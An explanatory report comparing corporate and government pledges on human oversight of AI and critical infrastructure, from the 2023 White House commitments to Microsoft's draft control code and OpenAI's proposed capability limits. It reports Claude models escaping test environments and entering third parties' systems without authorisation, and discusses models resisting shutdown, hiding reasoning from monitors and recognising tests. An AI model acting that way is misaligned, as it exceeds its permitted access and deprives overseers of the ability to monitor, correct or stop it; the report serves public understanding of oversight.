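# Corporate commitments to human oversight of AI and to protecting critical infrastructure

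## What do these commitments cover, and what do their terms mean?

Companies that develop, host and sell artificial intelligence have publicly promised that people will be able to watch AI systems, correct them and stop them. Some have also promised to keep AI from damaging power, water, transport, finance and other essential services, whether through a fault in the AI or through misuse. Microsoft adopted six ethical principles for AI in 2018. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on controls for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

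The accord's full title uses "super intelligence" as a new official name for AI, regardless of how capable the systems are. On the day of the signing, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term. The order also asked for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The change has been inconsistent. A NIST (2026) web page updated the day after the signing has a heading about "using AI" above a sentence about "using SI".

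### Oversight and control

Human oversight means the arrangements by which people watch what an AI system does and can correct, overrule or stop it. Human control is the intended result, in which people, not the system, decide what it may do and whether it keeps running. Companies tend to use the two terms as synonyms. In *Governing AI* (2023), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described accountability as effective oversight of machines by people, and summed this up as "we must always ensure that AI remains under human control". But a company can have oversight without control. If an operator approves four hundred AI recommendations in a shift without reading them, the AI is in practice making the decisions.

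Oversight takes four main forms. The strictest is approval before an action, where the AI proposes something and a person must agree before it happens. This is the strict meaning of "human in the loop". The second is supervision, where the AI acts by itself while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. The third is the power to shut the system down. The fourth is accountability afterwards, when people use records to work out what the system did and who must answer for it.

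These forms of oversight fail in different ways. Approval takes time, and it does little good if the person approving does not understand the proposal. Supervision works only if somebody notices trouble soon enough. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, warns that with AI that directly influences physical equipment, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". The agencies also ask operators to compare an AI system's false alarms with the number of real faults. Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of real faults and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of healthy readings. If one reading in a thousand is a real fault, only about one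 alarm in eleven is genuine, and people soon start ignoring the alarms.

Shutting down an AI system does not necessarily leave the equipment it was running in a safe condition. Microsoft tried to address this in 2023 by proposing that the law require "safety brakes" in AI that controls critical infrastructure. Accountability depends on good records. CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI system's inputs and outputs, with the time of each, under an identity separate from those of human users and ordinary machines, so that an investigator can tell whether the AI or a person changed a setting.

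The European Union has put most of this into law in its AI Act's article on human oversight. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. The general requirements do not include approval before every action. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the article also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

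Agencies sometimes use "human in the loop" loosely. CISA and its partners apply it to an engineer who puts an AI recommendation through the plant's normal change procedure, and also to points where a person can intervene while the AI is rewriting control logic. Only the first clearly amounts to approval, so a company's promise of a human in the loop may not mean that the system waits for a person to approve its actions.

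### Critical infrastructure and the machines that run it

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm a society. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) quotes the definition US law has used since 2001: systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or national public health or safety. Private companies own much of this infrastructure. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* lists the 16 sectors the government sorts it into: chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defence industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; healthcare and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste;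 transportation systems; and water and wastewater.

The European Union's directive on the resilience of critical entities defines critical infrastructure by the services that depend on it. An essential service is one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. Critical infrastructure is any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or any part of one, that is necessary for providing such a service. A single pumping station could therefore qualify if a town's water supply depended on it, whereas the American definition would require its loss to harm the nation. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities, based on factors such as the number of users and the area an incident could affect. They must notify each entity within a month, so European operators can know officially that they are on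 the list.

The term "critical infrastructure" can be read narrowly or very broadly, as US government lists show. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Department of Homeland Security's asset database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear power plants. Cities also counted assets differently, with San Francisco entering its whole light rail system as one asset and New York entering its subway stations separately. A later and much stricter list had 1,404 assets in May 2021, of which the department rated 88 as especially critical. A company that promises to protect "critical infrastructure" without defining it could mean those 88 places or a large part of the economy.

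Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as valves, pumps and breakers. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes the process, which produces the output, from the controller, which keeps the process within specification.

In a closed loop, the result of a controller's action feeds back into its next decision. For example, a pump might fill a town's water tower while a sensor measures the water level. A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer connected to both the sensor and the pump, starts the pump when the water drops below three metres and stops it when the water reaches five. The loop would be open if the pump ran from 2 to 5 a.m. every day regardless of the level. In manual mode, a person switches the pump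 on and off.

The utility can use AI at several points in this arrangement. A model on its office network can forecast demand and recommend that the operator fill the tower early. Another can check the pump's readings for signs of wear and raise an alarm. A model can also change the three-metre and five-metre settings itself, in which case the AI controls the pump, even though the old controller still sends the start signal. According to CISA and its partners, operators typically use large language models, the kind behind chatbots, on the business side, with data exported from the plant. Predictive models run closer to the equipment, and some modern controllers already run small ones. The agencies advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop.

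Errors here, unlike those in an office system, have physical results. A wrong number in the pump's controller can empty the tower. NIST's list of possible incidents also includes false information sent to operators, which may hide an unauthorised change or lead them to do the wrong thing. This directly threatens oversight, because a supervisor whose screen shows four metres of water in an empty tower has no reason to step in.

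### Three dangers that pledges run together

A statement about AI and critical infrastructure can refer to three different dangers. The first is that AI operating the infrastructure fails. For example, a model that manages a water utility's pumps might let a water tower run dry during a heatwave unlike anything in its training data. The second is that people use AI to attack infrastructure, for example to find a flaw in the utility's software or to write a convincing email that gets an employee's password. The third is that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other systems, may enter a computer system without authorisation, even when no attacker directs them there.

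This last danger has already occurred during testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into third parties' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents. The September accord therefore commits the signatories to ensuring that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

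The official categories predate these events. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes the three that CISA issued in December 2023: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. The second covers parts of two of the dangers above, because an attacker who feeds false data to the utility's own model causes AI that runs infrastructure to fail. Agents that break in unprompted have no category of their own. They fit under design failures only because CISA worded that category broadly enough to include any "unintended behavior" that harms infrastructure.

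The distinction matters because the safeguards differ, and different people are responsible for them. An approval step at the water utility guards against mistakes by the utility's own AI but does nothing to stop a criminal using a chatbot elsewhere. The AI developer's refusals and account monitoring help against the criminal, as does the utility's own security. The first defence against a straying agent is whoever set up its test environment and decided which networks it could reach. Plants have become more exposed to both criminals and straying agents as their technology has changed. NIST notes that operational technology used to be isolated and run on specialised hardware and software, but now increasingly uses standard computers and network connections.

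There are no good official figures for how likely these risks are. GAO reviewed 17 US risk assessments covering the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and one subsector, which agencies had 90 days to write. Only one assessment gave the likelihood of the risks it identified, and none properly combined likelihood with the size of the harm.

### Who can keep the promise

Four roles matter. A model developer trains the AI model and can change how it behaves. A cloud provider runs the data centres where the model operates and can cut off a customer. A supplier builds AI into something an infrastructure operator buys, such as monitoring software for pumps. The operator runs the infrastructure, including the pumps, and deals with the consequences when they stop. One company may hold several of these roles. Google, for example, develops the Gemini models and also sells cloud services. A large cloud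 company may also be an operator of critical infrastructure, because information technology is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors in the United States.

The promise that "people can always stop the AI" means different things depending on who makes it. The developer can withdraw the model, the cloud provider can shut off access to it, and the supplier can build an off switch into the product. But only the operator knows, for example, whether a water tower is nearly empty and whether staff are on hand to run the pump themselves. If any of the others stops the AI, that could cause the failure it was meant to prevent. CISA and its partners want operators to keep control of critical functions wherever the AI is hosted, and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They also advise operators to write responsibilities for AI security, incident response and audit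 into their cloud contracts.

"Infrastructure" is easy to misread in this context. In a 2023 paper, Microsoft proposed dividing legal responsibility between an applications layer, a model layer and an infrastructure layer. The infrastructure layer meant the data centres that run AI, while "critical infrastructure" in the same paper meant things like the electrical grid, the water system and city traffic flows.

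### How to read a promise

The commitments differ in how hard they are to abandon. A principle is the weakest, because it states only an aim, such as keeping AI under human control. A published policy is firmer because it describes what the company will do, though the company can usually rewrite it alone. Companies make a joint pledge in front of one another and often a government, so backing out is more embarrassing. A customer can enforce a contract term, and a legal duty binds the company whether or not it agreed.

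The order indicates how enforceable each type of commitment is, but little about what it requires. A cloud contract signed this year can require a provider to report an AI fault within hours, while a law may be years from taking effect. Government guidance can also become binding. The 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is expressly voluntary, but if an operator copies its recommendations into a supply contract, the supplier must follow them.

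Five questions help with a promise of any kind:

1. Who must act? "The industry" is nobody in particular. The EU's oversight article splits the work between the provider, which builds safeguards in or specifies them before sale, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and carries out the measures left to it.
2. What triggers the duty? It might be the sale of a system, a test result or an incident. Qualifiers matter here. The overseers' abilities in the EU article apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument in every case.
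3. By when? The date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* is 2 December 2027 for the uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered through existing EU product-safety law. Until then the oversight duty is on the books and not yet in force.
4. Who checks? It could be the company's own staff, an outside auditor or a regulator. The White House accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard notes that it sets up no common auditor and specifies no single method of testing.
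5. What follows a breach? Under a contract, the customer may claim damages or leave. The AI Act has a chapter on penalties. As for the accord, Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves.

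## What have companies jointly promised?

Five joint pledges deal most directly with human oversight and critical infrastructure. Seven companies made the first at the White House in July 2023, and sixteen made the second at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The other three followed in late 2026: the White House accord on 29 September, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, and the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December.

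### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. They promised that their own staff and outside experts would test new models before major releases for dangers including biological and chemical risks, help with hacking, and the ability to control physical systems. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and governments, protect the files that make up unreleased models, encourage outsiders to report flaws, label AI-made sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. Finally, they agreed to study risks to society and build AI for problems such as climate change.

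Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, and the companies meant them to last until regulation covering much the same issues took effect. A company could run every test, find that its model was good at attacking industrial equipment, publish the finding and still release the model without breaking the commitments.

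In the Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess their frontier models for potential harms, to set thresholds at which those harms become "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate the risks, according to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*. The signatories included most of the large American developers, along with Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China.

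Each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. For example, one developer's threshold might be a model that gives a beginner serious help breaking into a power company's control network, while another's might be a model that can carry out the whole attack alone. Both companies could then keep the promise even if one sold a model that the other considered intolerable.

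The Seoul text gave each company until the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, to publish a safety framework stating which safeguards a model with particular dangerous capabilities must have. Companies could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justified.

### The White House accord and its first deadlines

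The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its subtitle as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. President Trump also signed, but only the companies have duties under the accord.

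The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a partisan American outlet, quotes most of the text. It begins with a statement of belief, that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. For companies that train and deploy frontier models, this starts with internal processes to ensure that the technology "behaves as intended" and that they find and fix problems promptly. Four layers of controls and audits follow:

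1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their developers meant them to have) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team. Its job is to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any issues.
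3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses from outside whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. The committee oversees the arrangements, receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, and committed to taking the steps whether or not anyone requires them to.

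The outside auditor checks only whether a company's controls work as intended. If those controls cover models that steal passwords but not models that tamper with pump controllers, the company could pass the audit with that gap in place. The accord also lacks the Seoul promise to hold a model back. Its signatories must remedy the issues they identify, but none of the four layers requires them to stop training or delay a release in the meantime.

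Dates came two months later. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies, and the White House issued a statement afterwards. The list of companies now had SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, in place of xAI. CNA (2026) quotes these milestones:

- By 31 December 2026 the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and to engage outside auditors who will keep watch on the safety of their models.
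- By the same day they agreed to announce a process for implementing internal controls on their models' alignment.
- By 31 January 2027 they "committed to" having minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord.

The board review is the weakest of these milestones because a company need only aim to convene its committee, so one that tries and fails has still met it. In September the companies undertook to ensure that their models do not break into other systems, but the announcement due in December need only describe how they will put in place the controls meant to achieve that. The announcement is also the only milestone that clearly involves public disclosure, since a company can hire an auditor without naming the firm or publishing its findings.

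Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so for the first few weeks the auditors may have few agreed standards to audit against. That could turn out well if the auditors help write the standards, though they would then be auditing companies against rules partly of their own making.

News coverage has made the milestones sound firmer than they are. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes "minimum standards for AI oversight". The White House's phrase was "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which leaves open whether the six companies will share one minimum or each write their own. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies set a January date for board reviews, but omits the original "aim to".

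### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty participants on 9 November, many by video, to follow up talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June. Six governments signed the resulting text: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report based on the Canadian prime minister's announcement, lists ten corporate signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations also signed: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri.

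The French presidency presented the Paris declaration as the first to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That somewhat overstates its novelty, since sixteen companies had already made promises in Seoul. The difference is that governments and companies signed the same text in Paris, while the companies in Seoul had their own. The declaration's official status is modest. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is labelled a "diplomatic statement", and the French presidency filed its own copy under press releases.

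The signatories hold that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. They commit to a shared framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, to responsibility and accountability for everyone involved, and to exchanging information and early warnings. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the fullest account of these commitments. Evaluations will pay particular attention to loss of control over AI systems and to malicious use, especially in cybersecurity and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, which would let outsiders compare different companies' models. They will also strengthen the reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control.

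Developers of advanced models take on four duties of their own: telling the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, enabling qualified independent experts to evaluate those systems, setting up mechanisms to interrupt their operation, and strengthening internal oversight. Governments, which have no duties under the White House accord, here plan secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers and undertake to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

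The commitments to test and to stop are less definite than they first look. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies will permit "some" independent testing. It also reports that they will shut down their systems when things go wrong, but ABC Color reports only a duty to create the means of doing so. Under ABC Color's version, a developer could keep the promise by building an effective off switch, then decide during an incident that the situation did not call for using it.

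Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement included neither a timetable nor sanctions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the Call has no means of enforcement.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles convened AI leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy meetings, then facilitated confidential discussions. The ten principles came out on 4 December at a Buckingham Palace reception. HeadTopics' *King Charles and Tech Giants Set Out 10 Human-Centred AI Principles* (2026) reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped to develop them. Helping to develop a text is a weaker commitment than signing it, and makes it harder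 to say later which companies have obligations under it.

The principles centre on human responsibility for the highest-stakes decisions. They describe AI as "an essential engine of human progress" and prudence at the frontier as common sense. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and it should serve people and the environment. The principles also call for sharing its benefits and burdens fairly and widening opportunities for fulfilling work and education.

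According to the launch statement in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the principles aim to frame values and limits against which people can judge their choices, "not to prescribe a regulatory system." They do not work as operating rules, and their sponsors did not intend them to. In the statement's most practical passage, Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, comments that putting the principles into practice means settling who is accountable at each stage of an AI system's life, from design to decommissioning; testing and monitoring systems as they change; and being equipped to intervene when something goes wrong.

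### Five questions, five pledges

| Pledge | Who must act? | What triggers the duty? | By when? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, sixteen by July 2024 | Mainly the release of a model more powerful than those then available | No dates | Outside experts help test models; nobody has the job of checking compliance | Nothing specified |
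| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies | A risk that reaches the company's own threshold | Safety frameworks by February 2025 | The company, which explains what part outsiders play, if any | Nothing specified |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Training or deploying a frontier model | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, under the December milestones | Internal team, external auditor or evaluator, board committee | The company fixes the issue; no penalty |
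| Paris Call, November 2026 | Ten companies and six governments, each according to its role | Evaluation of an advanced model, or a serious incident | No timetable | Qualified independent experts evaluate models; no inspector of the pledge itself | No sanctions |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | AI developers and users in general | Nothing specific | No dates | Nobody in particular | Nothing; the principles are not binding |

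The accord has the most developed provisions for checking whether companies keep their promises, and it is the only agreement with deadlines still to come. Only in the Seoul commitments did companies promise outright to give up a model in some circumstances.

### How firm is the wording?

News reports differ on how firmly the accord commits its signatories. Its four layers, as The Western Journal quotes them, begin with bare verbs such as "implement", "empower" and "designate". Infosecurity Magazine wrote that companies "should" establish the layers, Business Standard that they are "expected to" act, and Yeni Şafak that each firm "must". The accord's closing statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" comes closest to settling the matter. It is stronger than "should", because the companies are speaking for themselves and not advising others, but "must" goes too far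 for a text that created no legal duty.

The Seoul text uses "will" for its main commitments and "should" for guidance on what a risk assessment ought to consider. A company that published no thresholds would therefore break a commitment, but one whose risk assessment left out some of those considerations would only be departing from guidance.

One change in wording between September and December could matter more than any of these. The September accord bars models from getting into technical systems in "unintended" ways, while the White House's December statement uses the word "unexpected". Anthropic has disclosed four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems, so a fifth would be unintended but hardly unexpected. The new wording may just be loose drafting, but if it is included in the companies' minimum standards, a developer that had predicted a break-in could argue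 that the rule did not cover it.

### Human control and human responsibility

The Dumfries principles, as HeadTopics reports them, refer to human responsibility. The launch statement also includes a promise of human control that is not one of the principles. In it, George Osborne, who runs OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for working with governments, said that those building AI have a responsibility to ensure "that people are always in control".

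Someone can be responsible for an AI system's decision without having had control over it. Suppose a water utility lets an AI system set pump pressures overnight with nobody watching, and a main bursts. The utility's director is responsible for the decision to use the system and may have to answer for the damage, but nobody was in control when the pressure rose. A company can keep a promise of responsibility with good records and a named person, even if that person learns of the decision the next morning, but a promise of control requires somebody who could have decided otherwise, or stopped the system, in time.

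The principle applies only to the highest-stakes decisions, which narrows it further because somebody has to recognise the stakes in advance. Changing a pressure setting, for example, is routine on most nights, so operators may not notice when the stakes are high. King Charles put the idea more strongly than the principles do when he said at the reception that "the decisions will remain ours", along with the consequences.

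The accord's test is instead whether the technology "behaves as intended" by its developer. An agent designed to change pump settings without asking anyone would pass that test every time it did so. The promise is still worth having, since a model that doesn't follow its developer's intentions is unlikely to follow anyone else's. But it concerns how reliably the model behaves and doesn't limit how much the developer lets it decide. The Paris Call comes closest to control in the strict sense, because a mechanism to interrupt a model lets a person overrule it.

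### Where critical infrastructure comes in

Companies have named critical infrastructure in their own policies, as Microsoft did when it proposed safety brakes in 2023, but their joint pledges mostly address it indirectly. The 2023 signatories agreed to test whether models could control physical systems, which is the closest any of the five pledges comes to addressing operational technology. Under the Seoul pledge, each company defines the severe risks its thresholds cover, so each decides whether to include an attack on a power grid.

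None of the accord's four layers mentions critical infrastructure. They cover it only through the terms "cybersecurity" and "technical systems". A hospital network and a water utility's control room are both technical systems, so the ban on unintended access by AI agents applies to them. But the accord sets no higher standard for systems whose failure could endanger a town than for a shop's website. Judging by the accord's own list, the "critical areas" in the December statement are subjects for monitoring, such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, rather than sectors such as energy and water.

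The Paris Call makes cybersecurity and loss of control priorities for both evaluation and incident reporting. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes the aim of flagging "serious cyber and AI control incidents". Such early warnings could help a grid operator if they were shared beyond the companies and governments that signed. A decision to cut power to a city would surely count among the highest-stakes decisions under the Dumfries principles, but the principles contain no guidance specifically for the people who run the grid.

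The pledges therefore deal mainly with criminals who use AI to attack infrastructure and AI agents that break into it unprompted. They cover much less of the third danger, the failure of AI that an operator has installed to run its own equipment. This is partly because the signatories are mostly model developers and include no electricity or water companies.

### Who stayed out

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part in all five pledges. Google has joined all but the Paris Call. Meta signed the accord and both earlier pledges, but not the Paris Call. In 2026, Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the White House accord. Amazon signed pledges in 2023 and 2024 but neither of those two. Although Microsoft and Amazon had not signed the accord, Zuckerberg welcomed it as a commitment by the leaders of "every major American lab".

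The United States and China are the most important governments missing from the Paris Call. BetaKit notes both absences, along with those of Google and Meta, but gives no reason for them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the meeting, as did the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, according to *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. The report adds that the French list of participants included no official representative of the European Union. Britain and Sierra Leone are also absent from the signatories. Global News counts Japan among the first governments to endorse the text, but the other published lists do not.

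Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, came closest to giving an explanation. Libnanews reports that she supported closer exchanges on assessing risk but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute and planned to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. No Chinese company signed the accord or the Paris Call, so Zhipu AI, which signed in Seoul, remains the only Chinese developer among the original signatories of these pledges. The Paris Call is still open to new signatories.

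## What does a company promise when it says people will control its models?

The joint pledges leave each developer to decide what control over its own models means. Developers set this out in two kinds of document. One is a rulebook that describes how the model should behave, for example that it must let people shut it down, and the developer tries to train the model to follow it. The other is the safety framework that companies promised in Seoul, which sets rules for the developer. Both are meant to prevent what Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) calls a "loss of control", in which a deployed model undermines people's control so effectively that they can no longer reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down.

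A company can't guarantee how a model will behave, because training makes some behaviour much more likely without making it certain. A rule that models must not resist shutdown therefore amounts to a promise that the company will train models not to resist, test whether they do, and respond if the tests go badly. Even that promise is weaker if the company words it loosely. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that ambiguous use of "oversight" and "control" could undermine attempts to design or evaluate systems that people must supervise.

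### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft's AI division published a 37-page draft, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct, on 14 September 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) gives the fullest account of its rules on control, which Microsoft calls Human Control Requirements:

- A model must respect attempts to interrupt it, correct it or shut it down.
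- It must stay within its authorised task, set itself no goals of its own, and stop working when the authorisation expires.
- It must not widen its own access or get round the restrictions of the environment it runs in.
- It must not hide the traces of its actions from human auditors.

Suppose a water utility gives an agent one night's access to its maintenance records so that it can draft a repair schedule. Under the code, the agent should read only those records, even if it finds a password for the pump controls that would let it check a reading. It should stop when its access runs out in the morning, even if it hasn't finished. If it can finish only by breaking a rule, Microsoft wants it to fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

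A model told to stop may need to leave a task half-finished. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), from a Greek technology site, describes a test in which a model has to halt a file transfer without undoing the completed steps on its own initiative. Undoing them would be a further action that nobody has approved, even if it looked helpful, and deleting half the copied files could do more damage than leaving them where they are.

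The ban on hidden reasoning covers a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and its messages to other AI systems. Both must stay intelligible to people, so that researchers or automated monitors can follow what the model is doing. For example, two agents could not develop a private shorthand, even if it were faster.

The code ranks above the policies of the operator (the organisation that deploys the model), which rank above the user's instructions. Operators and users can adjust much of a model's behaviour, but neither can switch off the Human Control Requirements or Microsoft's Absolute Constraints, a separate list of prohibited uses that includes help with weapons and offensive cyber operations. Microsoft acknowledges that some authorised organisations, in fields such as national security and defensive cybersecurity, may need capabilities that ordinary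 configuration doesn't allow. How the final code handles these cases will affect how absolute the constraints are.

The code is still a draft, and Microsoft has not trained any of its current models on it. The six-week consultation ended in late October. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it to guide development from 2027, but no final version had appeared by early December. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* notes that the code covers only Microsoft's in-house MAI models. Microsoft has relied on OpenAI's technology for years, and the code promises customers nothing about any OpenAI model that their Microsoft products run on.

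Microsoft's evidence that its models will follow the rules is thin so far. Its first set of evaluations covers 15 behaviours, and the published examples are synthetic conversations that Microsoft generated with one of its own models. A conversation can show whether a model recognises that it should stop, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent with real passwords and a half-finished job will stop.

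### How other developers' rules compare

Digital Trends presents Microsoft's code as drawing a clear line against Anthropic's approach. The companies differ on moral status, with Anthropic uncertain whether its models have any and Microsoft stating flatly that its own are not conscious. Their positions on shutdown are close. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, generally above even its broader ethical judgement. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown and retraining to get its way.

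Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect and a model could end up with bad values without knowing it, so people need to be able to correct it even when it is confident that they are wrong. For example, Claude could decline to raise the pressure in a water main because it expected the main to burst, but it could not lock the engineer out of the controls.

Any rule about accepting control has to settle whose control the model should accept, and the word "appropriate" addresses this. A model that took direction from whoever was running it would be very easy to control, but it would be just as useful to a thief who stole its files and began issuing orders and corrections. Under the constitution, Claude should withdraw its help if it has strong evidence of such a theft, but it should still not engage in sabotage or resist being shut down.

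Under the late-2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, a model may pursue only goals that follow from legitimate instructions. OpenAI specifically rules out self-preservation, evading shutdown and accumulating resources as ends in themselves. That wording alone leaves a gap, because a model might evade shutdown to finish an assigned task. OpenAI narrows the gap by also requiring agents to act within an agreed scope of autonomy.

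The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is addressed to the company, not the model. It covers the risk that a misaligned model could interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut it down. Google DeepMind checks whether a model's reasoning could let it get round basic oversight. At the first level of concern, the company favours automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning, but it accepts that this may not be enough once a model can reason effectively in ways that people can't monitor.

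Both this framework and Microsoft's code therefore depend on written reasoning that people can read and that accurately reflects what the model is doing. If the reasoning stops being accurate, a monitor could read all of it and still miss the problem.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A shutdown switch is useful only if people can tell when to use it. An AI might, for instance, redesign the protection settings of a national power grid, intending every change to help. Engineers could still shut it down, but if none of them could follow the design, they would have no basis for deciding whether to do so.

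OpenAI proposes a limit on how far AI capabilities may exceed human ones. The limit could rise as people become more confident in safety techniques and as human capabilities grow. OpenAI also proposes a series of capability thresholds. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on monitorability, which Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes as whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI's reason is that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A week earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested what a developer might have to show. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he wants developers to hold back until they reach a concrete milestone,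 such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. He also expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse, and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them.

In Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, Altman expects monitorability and alignment to hold back AI progress first. Soon afterwards, he expects society to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

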